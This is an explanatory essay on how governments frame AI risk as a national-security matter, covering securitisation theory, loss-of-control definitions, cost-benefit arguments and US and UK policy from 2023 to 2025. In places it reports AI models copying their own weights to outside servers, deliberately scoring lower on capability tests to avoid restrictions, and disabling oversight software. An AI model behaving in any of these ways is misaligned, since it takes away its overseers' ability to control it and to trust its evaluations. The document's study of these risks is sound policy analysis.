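# National-security framings of AI risk in government

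## What is a security framing of AI risk?

A security framing of AI risk presents the dangers of artificial intelligence as threats to a state, its citizens or its institutions, and therefore as the responsibility of bodies that handle such threats, such as intelligence agencies and defence ministries. It competes with other framings of the same dangers. Since 2023, people who warn governments about advanced AI have spoken less about human extinction and duties to future generations, and more about national security, rivalry with China and the loss of human control over AI systems.

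A frame is a choice about what the threat is, whom it threatens, who must respond and with what tools. *Securitisation Theory*, an introduction to the academic field published by E-International Relations, reduces this choice to three questions: security for whom, from what, and by whom? Facts alone rarely settle the answers. Two people can agree on how high a river rose but disagree on whether poor planning was to blame for the flood, and they will then want different responses.

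### One escape, four frames

Suppose an AI company is testing a new model, and the model copies its weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) to rented servers outside the company's network. It keeps running there, and the company cannot find or shut down every copy. This case is invented, but the copying has a laboratory precedent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, describes a study in which researchers presented code and weights to a model as its own, and the model copied them to new servers when it had the opportunity.

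| Frame | Who is harmed | Who is responsible | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential | Humanity, including people not yet born | Every developer of systems that nobody can reliably control | A halt or ban on the most capable systems; research into making AI follow human intentions |
| Misuse | The victims of a particular attack | The person who set the system loose or exploits it | Vetting of users, technical safeguards, prosecution |
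| Loss of control as a security threat | The state, its infrastructure and its public | The developer, with the system itself in the adversary's place | Early warning, compulsory incident reports, containment and emergency plans |
| Great-power competition | The country that falls behind | The rival state | Faster development at home, obstacles for the rival, light regulation |

The existential framing concerns human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. In this framing, the escaped model matters mainly as a forerunner, because a later one might be too capable for anyone ever to recover. Any laboratory in any country could cause that outcome, so the remedy has to cover all of them. ControlAI, a non-profit supported by over 100 parliamentarians, therefore wants a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly all fields, according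 to a House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026. The weak point of this framing is its forecast, on which experts disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some find extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never acquire the abilities needed or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

Misuse is harm that people do with AI as a tool. For example, somebody may design or instruct a model to escape, out of malice or because they believe humans should have less control over AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* allows for both motives but treats them as a less common concern than misalignment, which is a system's own tendency to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers, users or society intend. Police forces and intelligence agencies can handle a misuse case without changing how they think, because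 they can look for a culprit.

When officials treat loss of control as a security threat, they still see the AI system as the source of danger, but they focus on harm to a particular country. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) lists loss of control alongside cyberattacks on critical national infrastructure. It proposes a regime that borrows from civil nuclear power, aviation and hazardous biological research. Developers would have to make a "national security case" before deploying a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, and then report incidents to a government agency. The agency would be involved in changing the developer's safety and security procedures after an incident.

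In the competition framing, the escape is a secondary concern. It is treated as a setback for a national champion or as a reason to stay ahead of a less careful rival. A speaker can use it to argue for a pause or for a rush that may make further escapes more likely. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) objects that policymakers who equate leadership in AI with national security create "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation", because every choice about rules becomes a question of national survival. The article finds that large AI companies also equated the two when the US government asked for comments on its AI Action Plan. Amazon, for instance, wrote that policies favouring "technological dynamism and open markets" served national security best.

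Speakers mix these frames freely. For example, a demand that companies guard their model weights against theft fits the security frame and the competition frame equally well. Race-compatible rhetoric means arguments for AI safety whose wording also suits the goal of beating a rival state.

### What counts as losing control

Loss of control essentially means that AI systems act outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it, but official definitions vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and leaves open whether they might recover it. A bill that US senators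 Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 is much broader. It includes a system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators", which, read literally, covers a coding assistant that edits a file against its user's instructions.

Such differences matter once agencies have to act on the term. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, warns that without a workable definition officials may raise alarms over minor events and discredit the whole concern. Stix and colleagues placed twelve scenarios from the literature on two scales, one for how many people an event harms and how badly, the other for how hard the harm is to interrupt. From this they drew three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" causes too little harm to reach the economic threshold at which the US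 Department of Homeland Security and other agencies count an event as national. "Bounded" loss of control could significantly affect homeland security, but people could contain it, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control ends in human extinction. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are rough, but the categories help to explain how a security official, who has bounded cases in mind, and someone worried about extinction can use the same phrase for different events.

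"Loss of control" had other meanings in government before it was applied to AI. Stix and colleagues found that in American defence documents it can mean that an adversary has seized an autonomous or nuclear weapon, that information has leaked, or that something has gone wrong in air combat. In aviation it can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flightpath.

Loss of control can be active or passive. In active loss of control, an AI system undermines oversight, for example by disabling the software that monitors it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this requires the capability to undermine oversight, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gives the system access and opportunity. Passive loss of control can happen without such behaviour. People hand over decisions to systems that are too fast or too opaque to supervise, or trust automated answers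 too much, until nobody is exercising real oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that people could also release highly autonomous systems on purpose, which makes some cases of lost control close to misuse.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that most of this literature never defines control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, if the things they depend on are disrupted enough. Such cases are awkward for a security agency because there is no rogue system to track down.

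### Safety and security

Engineers usually use "safety" to mean protection against accidents and unintended behaviour, and "security" to mean protection against deliberate attack. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may corrupt the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and Bob repeats the computation to detect changes. The checksum is useless against Eve, an attacker who, unlike noise, can adapt to it by altering the message and computing a new checksum for her version. To stop Eve, Alice needs cryptography, in this case a code that depends on a secret key she shares with Bob.

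In government, "safety" and "security" point to different institutions. Wæver argued in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) that the idea of security is inseparable from its history of association with defence and the state, so describing a problem in security terms gives the state a leading role in solving it. Security establishments also have powers that a product-safety regulator normally lacks. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) mentions their capacity to classify information and to restrict who takes part in strategic AI programmes. The two terms still overlap in use. The 2025 International AI Safety Report counted malicious use as a safety matter, and that year the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute but kept loss of control as part of its work.

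Loss of control does not fit neatly under either safety or security. Lin and colleagues put misaligned objectives under safety, which is reasonable because no one has attacked the system. But safety tests work best when a system does not react to being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models that regularly identify evaluations as tests, and experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions. Models that behave this way resemble an adversary more than a source of random error.

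Lin and colleagues define a security problem as one with a valuable asset, an adversary who means harm, and a vulnerability that the adversary can exploit. An escaped AI model fits this definition poorly because it is both the asset and the adversary, and whether it "means" anything is open to dispute. Sir Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service MI5, avoided that dispute in an October 2025 speech quoted by the House of Lords Library. He said that "artificial intelligence may never 'mean' us harm", but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm. Wæver had found a similar difficulty in treating the environment as a security issue, since security practice developed around contests between opposing wills and pollution threatens people without intending to. An AI system that evades its overseers falls somewhere between pollution and an enemy that intends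 harm.

How an AI incident is classified determines how much damage responders are allowed to cause. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides recoverable incidents into accidental and adversarial ones. Accidental incidents, such as automated systems interacting too fast for people to step in, call for circuit-breakers that trip automatically, like trading halts on a stock exchange. Adversarial incidents involve a system that adapts to the response, and call for deliberate escalation. At the highest level of escalation, the authorities shut down power and production infrastructure and accept catastrophic collateral damage to prevent something worse. Preparing for such steps requires authorisation at the level of national security, whereas circuit-breakers are politically easy to adopt. The framework does not cover detection or verification, so responders depend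 on someone else to diagnose the incident, possibly within minutes.

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, draw on both traditions. They take their precedents from accidents in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, and their method from intelligence agencies, which use "indications and warning" to spot a threat before it arrives. They list seven behaviours to watch for, including deception and the unauthorised acquisition of resources, and grade the evidence from level 0, where nobody has observed any of them, to level 5, where control mechanisms have fundamentally failed. They argue that even a five per cent chance of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority, using the figure as a threshold for action rather than an estimate of the odds.

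### Securitisation

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, members of what is now called the Copenhagen School, treated security as a status that people give to an issue by speaking about it in a certain way. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) notes that traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorists do, but that governments since September 2001 have used terrorism, not traffic accidents, to justify large-scale surveillance and the suspension of civil rights.

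The process starts when a securitising actor, usually somebody in authority such as a minister, declares that something with a legitimate claim to survive faces an existential threat. The theory calls this thing the referent object. It is often the state, but it can be an economy, a national identity or an animal species. An audience, such as the public or a circle of political and military leaders, then has to accept the claim. If it does, the actor may take exceptional measures that the normal rules would not permit. Until the audience agrees, the actor has made only a "securitising move".

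"Existential" here means concerning the survival of the referent object, the thing to be protected, which need not be the human race. A warning that AI could kill everyone also has the form of a securitising move, with humanity as the referent object. But Wæver held that the concept of security refers to the state, and that the security of individuals or of the world has no comparable tradition. If he is right, there is no obvious ministry to handle a warning about all humanity, and advocates have a reason to restate it as a threat to one country.

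Audiences may readily accept that AI is a security threat. *High vs. Low AGI* argues that abstract threats meet little resistance because audiences have no direct experience to weigh against them, and cites visa limits on Chinese AI researchers as an example of successful securitisation. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) finds that rhetoric about AI threats has converged across the United States, the European Union and China, but that their institutions turn it into quite different policies.

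Much security talk about AI is not securitisation by the theory's own test. Ortega's incident regime would be a law with reporting duties, which a legislature could debate and amend like any other. But Gruetzemacher's shutdown of the power supply would clearly count as securitisation.

The theory's founders generally wanted fewer issues treated as exceptional. Wæver wrote that by saying "security", a state representative "claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary" to block a development. Elites decide when to make that claim and can make it for their own benefit. His main example was Cold War Eastern Europe, where governments regarded almost any contact between their citizens and the West as a threat. Western advocates of détente tried to persuade these governments to handle such contact as an ordinary political challenge, an aim he summed up as "less security, more politics!"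 The 1998 book called desecuritisation, the return of issues to normal bargaining, the preferred "long-range option". *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2011) also warns that treating an issue as exceptional implies a right to withhold information, so members of the public who would have wanted to end the emergency may never learn enough to try.

Critics have replied that some dangers deserve emergency treatment. Critical Legal Thinking cites the argument that the climate crisis is dire enough for governments to securitise it, since nothing else would mobilise the necessary resources. Advocates who worry about loss of control can make the same argument about AI, and can add that some incidents could, as Gruetzemacher observes, unfold faster than humans can make decisions. There would be no time to bargain during such an incident. Speed is a weaker reason to avoid debate beforehand, because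 somebody has to design the circuit-breakers and decide who may trigger them, and a parliament can debate both in public.

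## Why did advocates stop leading with extinction and future generations?

Much of the early case for acting on AI risk drew on longtermism, the view that improving the far future, perhaps thousands of years away, is a key moral priority. Many longtermists think extinction would be terrible mainly because an enormous number of people would never live. Advocates had several reasons to stop leading with this argument. It may not be needed to justify action, the movement most closely tied to it fell into disrepute, and government departments had no obvious way to act on it. Critics also complained that talk of extinction distracted from harms AI was already causing.

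### Counting only the living

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, find two faults in the longtermist argument as a guide for democratic governments. First, many people reject its premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. Second, the argument implies that a government should demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in extinction risk, which voters would not tolerate for long. Such a government might cut pensions and medical care, pay researchers to stay away from slightly risky technologies, or build sealed colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation.

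Shulman and Thornley instead propose cost-benefit analysis, which US agencies have had to apply to major regulations since the Reagan administration. The method puts a price on small reductions in the risk of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,420 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation currently sets it at $14.2 million in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which it updates for prices and incomes.

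Suppose a catastrophe would kill all of the roughly 340 million people in the United States, and a government programme lowers its probability by 0.1 percentage points. The programme averts 340,000 expected deaths, a benefit worth about $4.8 trillion. Shulman and Thornley's calculation is more cautious. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people out of fewer than 9 billion, so each American has at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in it. They use the lowest value of life in the department's 2021 range and assume the government pays the full cost at the start, while the benefit arrives ten years later.

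| Step | Everyone in the US dies | Shulman and Thornley |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in each American's risk of death | 0.1 points | 0.055 points |
| US population | 340 million | 330 million |
| Expected deaths averted | 340,000 | 181,500 |
| Value of a statistical life | $14.2 million | $7 million |
| Total value | $4.8 trillion | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting at 7% a year for ten years | $2.5 trillion | $646 billion |

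Shulman and Thornley estimate that a ten-year package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion, and the package passes a cost-benefit test even on their cautious figures. It still passes if the government counts only Americans alive today, who would receive about 80 per cent of the benefit. On the assumptions they consider more reasonable, including a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

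The least certain number is the reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. Adding his figures for engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they get a total risk of about 1.85 per cent per decade. They judge that their package would lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 1 in 1,000, but admit that they lack the space to defend this claim fully. AI is also a small part of the package, with at most $10 billion of the projected spending going to AI safety and governance and about $300 billion to pandemics. On the cautious figures, however, $10 billion for AI would be worth spending if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by just 1 in 65,000.

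The calculation places no value on foreigners' lives. If a catastrophe killed 5 billion people, spread evenly across the world's population, about 96 per cent of the victims would be from outside the United States. Shulman and Thornley agree that these deaths matter morally and point out that the Biden administration counted harm to foreigners when it estimated the cost of carbon emissions. They also suggest that other countries could share the expense.

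The standard cost-benefit test also ignores future people. It would treat a catastrophe that ended the species the same as one that killed equally many people but left enough survivors to rebuild. The test would therefore justify little spending on refuges, which would save few of the people alive today but might allow civilisation to recover. Shulman and Thornley propose adding what citizens would willingly pay for the sake of their moral commitments. At $5 per American, that would come to $1.65 billion a year. They argue that relying on the standard test would otherwise sacrifice little, because the best measures against extinction already pass it and further spending brings steeply diminishing returns.

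Other economic models support large spending. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) placed no value on future generations and still found that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year was justified in most of the scenarios he considered. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a benevolent planner who cannot stop AI development. Even if the probability of doom is at the very bottom of the range among AI experts, this planner would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to remove the danger.

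Whether to build the technology at all is a different question, because living people may gain a great deal by taking the risk. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) weighed the benefits of advanced AI against a one-time chance that it kills everyone. Under a standard assumption about how people value extra income (logarithmic utility), he found that people should accept a 33 per cent risk. More risk-averse people should accept 2 per cent or less, because extra goods are worth little to them compared with more years of life. But if AI also halved death rates, even they should accept about 25 per cent. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also considers only existing people. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and finds that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls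 the accelerationism he sees in Bostrom's paper abhorrent. Advocates who want money for safety research can therefore leave out future generations without weakening their case much, but those who want a long halt to AI development would lose an important part of theirs.

### A damaged movement

Longtermism had many followers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the best ways to help others, often by comparing charities and careers. Its most famous donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* still described the movement as "made famous by disgraced FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried".

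According to Politico, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money came mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and went through a non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon fellows worked for the three senators leading on AI legislation under the majority leader, Chuck Schumer. Another fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI, worked for Senator Blumenthal.

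The arrangement was legal, but Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called it a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that experts with Open Philanthropy funding would promote a licensing system that only a few companies could comply with. Horizon replied that it did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. Open Philanthropy denied that it or its grantees had financial motives.

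In *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Lazzaro (2023) retold the story for Fortune readers as a reminder of how vulnerable government is to special interests. She also reported that five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. By comparison, Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million that year for the first group of fellows, according to Politico.

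Around this time, Open Philanthropy renamed its "Longtermism" portfolio "Global Catastrophic Risks". Its *Glossary of Terms* explains that the risks could also threaten many lives in the near future. *Tom Barnes's quick takes* describes a similar shift at other effective altruist organisations and guesses that it was almost entirely due to worries about public relations. Shulman and Thornley make the same point as Open Philanthropy, so its stated reason is a real argument whether or not it was the main motive.

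The new name probably had wider appeal. *Testing framings of EA and longtermism*, by Rethink Priorities, reports pilot surveys in which longtermism did badly whether people saw the word, a description or both. About 1,200 British adults gave it an average of 4.75 on a seven-point scale of liking, compared with 5.95 for global catastrophic risk reduction and 6.00 for AI safety. The surveys sampled the general public, not officials, and did not test an appeal to national security. The closest term, "existential security", did relatively poorly with Americans.

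Changing the wording does not resolve every complaint. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the US Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. Advocates who still have longtermist motives but stop mentioning them invite more suspicion of this kind. Shulman and Thornley reject publicly backing cost-benefit analysis while privately lobbying for policies that go further. They want longtermists to commit to the compromise, partly because people who fear that longtermists would go too far may otherwise shut them out.

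The FTX scandal does not explain the timing very well, because leading AI scientists and executives signed a public statement on the risk of extinction in May 2023, six months after the collapse. The movement had also been funding security institutions for years. Open Philanthropy gave $55 million towards the 2019 launch of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Extinction and security were still part of the same pitch a month before Politico's article, when Jeff Alstott of the think tank RAND testified to a Senate homeland security subcommittee about existential risks from AI, particularly those involving biology. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

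### Mandates and methods

Government departments act within mandates, and Wæver's account of security implies that a warning about all humanity belongs to no obvious ministry. But defence ministries, intelligence agencies and homeland security departments routinely work to protect their own country's population from attack or disaster. They have budgets for events that may never happen and staff with clearance to read secret evidence. They are also used to planning without good statistics, since governments prepare for full-scale nuclear war even though one has never taken place.

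The principle behind such planning, as the philosopher Huw Price puts it in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), is that the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price notes that no institution yet has the job of applying this rule to AI. Advocates who approach a security agency are, in effect, borrowing an institution to do so. Price's main example suggests this may achieve little. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA had procedures for hearing engineers' concerns about the booster seals, but its managers went ahead with the launch anyway.

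Advocates had options besides security bodies. One was cost-benefit analysis, an established method, and American courts have struck down regulations that neglected it. Shulman and Thornley also mention a bill on global catastrophic risk that cleared a Senate committee in 2022 and provided for an interagency committee and a detailed assessment for Congress. But a cost-benefit test is mostly a tool for officials who already have a proposal in front of them. It does little to make politicians care about the subject, and Shulman and Thornley concede that politicians have few incentives to take up catastrophic risk.

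Policymakers were also hard to persuade about extinction because it sounded remote. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* said in 2025 that they tended to dismiss such concerns as overblown and speculative. It supported their focus on more urgent risks for the time being, but said they should understand the existential threat as AI systems became more general. Advocates can avoid some of this resistance by talking about a cyberattack or an escaped model that could endanger the public within a few years. This explanation is an inference from how departments work, and particular advocates may have had other motives.

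### Did extinction distract from present harms?

In June 2023, Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to compete for it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. It added that the idea lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. A few weeks earlier, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) had objected that global priorities should be urgent as well as important. It argued that if the industry leaders who signed the extinction statement thought current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once.

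Price replied to Nature that good regulation must address both kinds of risk, and that wrongly dismissing an extinction risk would do so much harm that the burden of proof lies with those who dismiss it. One objection is that this rule would let anybody block anything by describing a terrible enough outcome. Price answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, but this will only satisfy readers who trust those estimates. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, were more conciliatory, arguing that people worried about extinction should talk about present harms too, since reducing those harms may help prevent the larger ones.

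Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examine the distraction charge most carefully, in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They divide it into four alleged effects of talking about existential risk: more hype and investment, policy debates dominated by executives, corporate messaging about the future, and legislation aimed at future systems. For each, they ask whether it happened, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would take attention away from present harms.

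Most of these links are weak. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, where they usually played risks down. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the charge of distraction is largely unsupported, though they allow that some distraction is possible. Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, but readers can check the paper's arguments.

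Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk makes the public less concerned about immediate harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed participants news headlines about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, and showed a control group no headlines. The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which stayed higher than concern about existential risks. In the second experiment, however, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The effect did not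 reappear in the larger third experiment.

The public can worry about two AI risks at once more easily than a legislature can pass laws on both. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that Congress has so little time for technology that "we get one shot". The survey experiments did not test whether talk of extinction crowds out other legislation. Newsom's bills are some evidence that it doesn't, but they cannot show what legislators would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. The same objection applies to the security framing, since a hearing on escaped models takes time a committee could have spent on biased hiring software.

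## How did official language change from 2023 to 2025?

American officials were already describing AI as a national security problem in 2023, while scientists and company heads were warning about extinction. Over the next two years, officials shifted their emphasis towards competition with rival states and stopped mentioning some dangers, including bias, civil rights violations and, in several documents, loss of control.

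### Extinction and security in 2023

The best-known example of the existential framing is a single sentence from May 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) quotes the sentence, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and professors at Chinese universities. The sentence does not mention any state as a victim or rival, but security departments plan for pandemics and nuclear war, so the comparison gave officials a familiar category. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, argued that the world had worked together to reduce nuclear risks and should put the same effort into AI.

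*Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave security a much more practical role. It defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general-purpose model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Its three examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. The first two are forms of misuse, while the third put loss of control on an official list of security risks more than a year before the change of government. The order doesn't specify whether the model evades control by itself or helps a person to do so.

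Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Under the order, companies had to tell the government when they were training such models, how they protected the weights, and what their safety tests had found. Until official testing guidance existed, they also had to report any tests of whether a model could replicate itself, an ability that an escaped model could use to spread. The reporting duty initially applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data came mainly from biological sequences. It also covered computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. Running at its theoretical maximum, such a cluster would take about 12 days to reach the 10²⁶ threshold.

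Another part of the order invoked an existing national emergency over foreign cyberattacks. Biden directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could be used in such attacks. By the Copenhagen School's test, this use of emergency powers was closer to securitisation than the extinction statement, which called for making the risk a global priority but did not ask for exceptional measures.

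But the order's eight guiding principles also covered workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy. The order used the competition frame too. Biden wanted the United States to lead in AI, although he also promised to promote safety principles with other countries, "including our competitors".

Two days after Biden signed the order, Britain opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. It attributes the risks of frontier AI to "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control" and warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The words "extinction" and "national security" do not appear. Like the existential framing, the declaration treats misuse and loss of control as problems that all countries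 share and should solve together, which may have made the text easier for rival governments to accept. The participants also described human rights, fairness, privacy and the reduction of bias as critically important.

### The 2024 memorandum

A year later, Biden sent instructions to the heads of the Pentagon, the CIA, the National Security Agency and other parts of the government. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses the competition frame when it warns that a government that fails to use AI for national security "risks losing ground to strategic competitors". In the same frame, it makes recruiting skilled foreigners a national security priority, calls for faster permits for AI infrastructure, and orders intelligence agencies to identify how foreign powers might disrupt the AI supply chain.

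The memorandum also required the government to test for loss of control. The US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, had 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. Its staff were to check whether a model could assist cyberattacks, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, "autonomously carry out malicious behavior", or automate the development of other models with these abilities. The National Security Agency would run classified tests for cyber threats, and the Energy Department would do the same for nuclear threats. Where appropriate, the institute's tests would also cover discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression.

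The memorandum does not prove that the Biden administration had changed its mind about AI, since the 2023 order had called for a memorandum on national security, and instructions to intelligence chiefs will naturally emphasise threats and rivals. It does show that an administration could address competition, misuse, loss of control and civil rights in one document. It also shows a drawback of handling an issue through security institutions, because the public could not read the part about countering adversaries' use of AI, which went into a classified annex.

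### Paris, February 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, according to a US Code note in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. In another order that month, the White House told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and write a new action plan. The revocation ended a reporting duty for companies that was based on defence powers, so the new administration's first major change was to remove a security measure.

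The vice president presented the new approach in a speech three weeks later. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He argued that power plants and chip factories would win the AI future, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not. When a dominant company asks for safety rules, he said, politicians should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Berkeley researcher Deborah Raji had raised a similar worry about licensing in 2023.

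Vance mainly used the competition frame in the speech, but he also said a lot about threats. He accused authoritarian regimes of stealing AI and using it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and promised to protect American models and chips from "theft and misuse". He also said that concerns about safety would not all "go out the window", but he did not mention loss of control. He recalled holding a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, and compared AI to weapons that are "dangerous in the wrong hands" but useful in the right ones. The comparison works for misuse but not for loss of control, because a sword cannot act against its holder's wishes.

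Neither the United States nor Britain signed the summit's declaration. The version published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists 60 signatories, including China, the European Union and the African Union Commission. Its priorities include wider access to AI, jobs, sustainability and international cooperation. The signatories praised the earlier summits at Bletchley and Seoul for their work on safety, but did not mention misuse or loss of control or repeat Bletchley's warning of catastrophic harm. The only specific risk in their paragraph on trust and safety is to "information integrity". Attention to the most severe dangers had therefore faded among the governments that signed as well as in Washington.

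A British government spokesperson said the UK had not signed because the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, found it hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. Downing Street denied that it was following the Trump administration.

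The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), as reproduced by Digital Watch, opens with a note limiting it to civil uses of AI, in line with previous summits. Britain had accepted the Bletchley Declaration with the same limit, so the exclusion of military matters does not explain its refusal to sign this statement. A text about civil AI could still have covered cyberattacks by criminals or systems that escape their developers' control.

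The United States did not immediately explain why it had not signed, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). Vance's speech suggests that the United States objected to international regulation. If so, its reason differed from Britain's, which was that the text said too little about security. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in the same week.

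### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", then promised that commercial AI would "remain secure to our national security standards". Lutnick therefore kept the security framing while accusing others of abusing it, much as Wæver had warned that elites could invoke security for their own benefit.

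The institute's testing tasks changed as follows:

| Subject of tests | AI Safety Institute, October 2024 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes, as "demonstrable risks" |
| Autonomous behaviour by AI systems | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Discrimination, privacy and free expression | Where appropriate | Not mentioned |
| Adversaries' AI systems | Not mentioned | Yes, including backdoors and foreign influence |

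CAISI also became responsible for assessing the state of international AI competition and for opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. These tasks belong to the competition frame, unlike the weapons tests, which belong to the misuse frame.

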